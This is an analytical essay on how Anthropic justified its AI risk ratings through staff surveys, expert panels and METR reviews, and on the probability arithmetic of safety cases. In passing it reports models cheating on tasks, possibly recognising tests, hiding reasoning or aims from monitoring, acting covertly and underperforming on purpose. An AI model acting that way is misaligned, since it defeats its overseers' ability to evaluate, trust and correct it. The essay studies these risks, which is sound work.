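Anthropic's tests could no longer establish the first step. The model got the top score or close to it on most tasks in one research set. On another set it scored 0.613, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and surrounding software could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

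Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" thought the model met this threshold. Staff said it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. But they disagreed widely about how useful it was. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, or from 1.3 to 8 times as much work.

The staff's first answers also differed from "none." METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an earlier review of a different document that used the same survey, points out that three people had called such a replacement likely and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic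 counted that person as a no.

### What METR objected to

People misread survey questions, so it was reasonable to check surprising answers. But Anthropic checked only the alarming ones. Suppose four of the 16 respondents misunderstood the question, and as a result two wrongly answered "likely" and two wrongly answered "unlikely". Their errors would cancel out in the total. If Anthropic talked only to the people who had answered "likely", it would correct two errors and keep the two that made the model look safer.

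METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats this as a minor issue. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The five may also have been wrong at first. In METR's trial, software developers overestimated how much AI had helped them, and someone who does that may also overestimate how close a model is to replacing a colleague.

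METR was more concerned about the answers that staff could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 had ticked it straight away, their average estimate could have been 40%, which is not very low. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

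The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level that the answers would help to rule in or out. The most important question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also calls this issue minor.

The most obvious complaint is that the survey covered only 16people, which METR lists as a minor issue. Such a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty about what other staff thought. If five of 16 people give an alarming answer, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of all staff who would do so runs from 11% to 59%. A survey of 300 people would measure staff opinion more precisely, but that wouldn't help if they all had to tick a box that covers everything from 0% to 50%, or if most of them hadn't used the model long enough to know its limits.

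Two of METR's more serious objections would apply even to a perfect survey. First, ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous speed-up, because AI could run all the experiments and write all the code while people only chose the direction of the research. Second, Anthropic assumed without argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields, such as biology. METR thinks this is probably right, but says it lacks the expertise to check whether it holds for weapons or hacking.

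The missing reply affects the numbers less. An accurate statement would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't directly answer. Even so, METR (2026) counts this as a significant issue in its summary of the original review, and no reader could have discovered it from the published text. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

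### A conclusion that was better than its evidence

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because it had also run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had by then used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

Much of that evidence came after release, so Anthropic couldn't have used it when deciding whether to release the model. METR's agreement in May therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had good grounds for its confidence in February. Tomas, the invented evaluator, was also right about his model, even though he had trusted an untried test.

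However, Anthropic may have had better grounds than it published. It sent METR further material, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this to be meaningful evidence of lower risk, but still not enough without the outside evidence.

A few months of public use without reports of a problem are better evidence for some claims than for others. If a model could replace a researcher, someone would probably have noticed and said so, so the lack of reports is decent evidence that it can't. It is much weaker evidence against sabotage that might happen once in a million tasks. Either way, a company that needs months of public use to justify calling a risk "very low" can't do so on the day of release.

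Anthropic was less certain in the details than in the rating. It wrote that the gap between the model and full automation was "getting harder to demonstrate" with concrete tests. It had "low confidence" in its estimate that AI progress had been steady and expected future assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous". In August it rated the risk from automated research "low". According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave this rating with noticeably less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

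In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and that the new one reflected its uncertainty. Readers who see only the rating can't tell whether the company thinks the risk has grown or whether it has become less sure of its own judgment.

### Three reviews that ended in agreement

METR had reviewed two earlier Anthropic reports, both about sabotage, meaning actions by a model that make a later catastrophe more likely. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first as a practice run and published it with two reviews, one by colleagues at Anthropic and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report's main conclusion, and METR's two later reviews also agree with the main conclusions of the reports they cover.

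| METR's review | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the rating | Main doubts | Other grounds for agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, not fully negligible | Agreed | The model might pursue bad aims without writing down any reasoning about them | Earlier models, and the limited abilities of Opus 4 |
| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible | Agreed | The model may recognise tests; the staff survey is weak evidence of its limits | Weeks of public use without a major incident |
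| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed | The survey can't support the rating | METR's own tests and months of public use |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating but not with every step behind it. In March, METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests. METR had found 19 runs in which the model cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it hadn't checked the two models in exactly the same way. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR then became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other tests had undetected flaws.

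Anthropic and its reviewer agreed in all three cases, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic's method works. Catastrophes are so rare that a rating of "very low" risk would probably have been defensible without any tests. A harder check on the company and its reviewer would need to include some cases in which the risk was not low.

### Three chemists and a moving threshold

In September 2026 Anthropic again relied on a few experts when it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 didn't cross the CB-2 threshold, which covers AI that could replace rare specialists in chemical and biological weapons. Outside reviewers of the public evidence thought this conclusion was probably right, but noted that it depended heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

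Three opinions can easily be misleading. If half of all qualified chemists would judge a model dangerously helpful, there is a one-in-eight chance that three chosen at random would all judge that it isn't.

The reviewers also doubted one of the automated tests, in which the model had to design RNA sequences. Anthropic let the model process a million tokens (pieces of words), which would cost a customer about $50. People had two to three hours for the same task, and the reviewers estimated that this amounted to two to ten times the model's resources. The model might have scored higher with a larger budget.

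Like METR, these reviewers accepted the conclusion but criticised the support for it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than METR's because they worked only from what Anthropic had published. They objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of the chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders early access to test for other dangers.

Anthropic was also unsure about this danger in February, when it rated it "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". By August it had changed the threshold too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold.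 The change may be an improvement, since the old wording was vague, but anyone comparing "below the threshold" in two reports has to check that both use the same threshold.

### Asking every expert twice

Anthropic surveyed its staff and then went back to five of them, whereas in the Delphi method the organisers go back to everyone. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then show the group all the answers, usually without names, and everyone answers again. Anonymity lets a junior expert disagree with a famous one without embarrassment. Seeing the other answers gives people who misread a question a chance to find out, whether their mistake made their answer too alarming or too reassuring.

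Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a modified version of this method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to estimate how much AI would help criminals attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

The experts estimated quantities such as the number of attackers, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. They did this for several levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI could solve. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their disagreements in an online workshop between the two rounds.

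Murray and colleagues then checked whether the experts' uncertainty made sense. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually be less sure of it, and so give a wider range. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

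This tests coherence, not calibration, because the whole group could be far from the truth. It is also a little unfair to an expert who knows something the others don't and so has good reason to be confident alone.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the AI's assumed ability increased. Part of the difference may arise because probabilities, unlike the number of attackers, can't go above 100%.

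A few answers were odd. One expert's estimate of a quantity with AI was a third of the figure the researchers had given for attacks without it. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert ignored the figure, though the expert could also have believed that AI tools hinder criminals. Another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Readers can spot such answers and ask about the reasons for them only if the experts write down numbers.

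Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results to make decisions. They could not tell from the panel which experts were right, and they weighted all nine equally rather than by their record on questions with known answers. A reader can still see where these experts disagreed and by how much, which 16 ticks in a box marked "<50%" do not show.

### Putting probabilities on the steps of an argument

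Experts can also judge the separate steps of an argument instead of its conclusion. Engineers call this kind of structured argument a safety case. It starts with a main claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and breaks it into narrower claims that together imply it. The lowest-level claims rest on evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people give each of the lowest-level claims a probability and combine the results.

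Suppose a company argues that its model can't automate research, and the argument needs five things to be true. The tests measured the right abilities, the evaluators brought out the model's full ability, the model didn't underperform on purpose, better tools won't improve it much, and no partial form of automation is dangerous. The company is 95% sure of each. If the five steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

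0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If an argument depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, it supports only 77% confidence in its conclusion, but a reader may come away 95% sure. Barrett and colleagues found that a small fragment of a safety case, with seven components, needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. They doubt that anyone can be that sure of claims about the future.

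If the steps aren't independent, the answer can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 95% if all five steps always fail together, because there is then only a single 5% chance of failure. If no two steps can fail together, the five 5% doubts add up to 25%, which leaves 75%. Barrett and colleagues call this second calculation the "sum of doubts". It is the cautious choice when nobody knows how the steps are related.

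Dependence between the steps can therefore make a chain of safety claims stronger than simple multiplication suggests. But when a company multiplies small risks together to get a tiny one, dependence can make its case weaker than the multiplication suggests. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic did something similar in August. It split the risk from misalignment into types and treated each as a product of factors, with claims about how likely the misalignment is and how likely the company is to prevent the harm. Several of these claims rest on the same premise, that models are unlikely to be able to hide their actions from the company's monitoring.

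With invented numbers, we can see why a shared premise matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model can act covertly.

| | Chance of severe hidden misalignment | Chance that the company then fails to stop the harm | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't act covertly (95% likely) | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| The model can act covertly (5% likely) | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| **Weighted average** | **1.95%** | **23%** | **0.99%** |

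Multiplying the two averages in the bottom row gives 0.45%, less than half the correct figure of 0.99%. Most of the danger comes from the unlikely case in which the shared premise is false and both protections become weaker at once. A company can avoid this mistake by estimating the second factor on the assumption that the first problem has already occurred, and readers should check whether the company did so.

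A weak argument also doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. There is a 23% chance that one of the five steps is false, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. If a catastrophe would have only a 2% chance even when the argument fails, the total risk would be about 0.5%, and "very low" might be a fair description. But most of the reassurance would come from the 2%, which the five steps don't establish. METR was in roughly this position when it accepted Anthropic's rating on automated research.

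### How far an outside reviewer helps

A reviewer with access to a company can find problems that ordinary readers can't. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about its models. One was that training hadn't taught the models to keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Over the whole review, significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, though a few of the remaining issues were new.

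But METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into newer models. METR said it had to assume good faith for many claims, and that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

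Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's two 2026 reviews. It didn't, and the only change the veto power led to was a vaguer description of one minor issue. METR had permission to say publicly that it was doing the reviews, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared. METR still wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a review.

A reviewer may miss some problems because the company doesn't know about them either. In February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It then discovered that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. In that time about 50,000 people, mostly from outside contractors, had exchanged about 133 million messages with its models on those platforms. Anthropic found no clearly concerning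 misuse, but it retrospectively raised its February rating to "low". It wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

METR had not reviewed that part of the February report. Even a line-by-line review could have missed the gap, because Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. To find the gap, someone would have had to send a forbidden request through every route into the model and see whether the filter stopped it.

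For its August report, Anthropic used a reviewer that had far more access but was far less independent. It gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. It wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that Anthropic had removed an incident from which readers would have learned a lot about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. These findings are useful, but a Claude model is a poor choice for finding any blind spot that Claude models share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review of the report but didn't.

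Human reviewers can share blind spots with a company too. METR and Anthropic worry about similar dangers and rely on similar kinds of tests. Suppose you think a company's rating has an 80% chance of being right, and a reviewer who depends on the company's evidence agrees with it. If such a reviewer agrees with 95% of correct ratings and 80% of wrong ones, the agreement should raise your estimate only to about 83%. If the reviewer had independent evidence and agreed with only half of the wrong ratings, it should raise your estimate to about 88%. A reviewer's specific objections are often more informative than the final verdict, because anyone can check whether the company has answered them.

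Reviewers can reduce their dependence on a company's choices by doing their own assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which reposts METR's own announcement, adds that the companies decided which private evidence METR could make public but had no editorial control. METR still needed the companies' permission for access, so a company with something to hide could have declined to take part.

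### Questions to ask

A reader who comes across a risk rating that rests on opinion can ask:

- What event does the rating cover, over what period, and what probability does "low" or "very low" stand for?
- Which piece of evidence matters most, and what result would have changed the rating?
- How many experts did the company ask, how did it choose them, and how long had they used the model?
- Could the experts have given an answer as low, or as high, as the published rating?
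- What did they say at first, and did the company go back to all of them or only to some?
- Which assumption do several steps of the argument share, and what happens to the risk if it is false?
- Has the company changed its threshold since the last report?
- What did outside reviewers see that the company hadn't selected, and could the company have stopped them from publishing?
- How much of the evidence did the company have when it made its decision?
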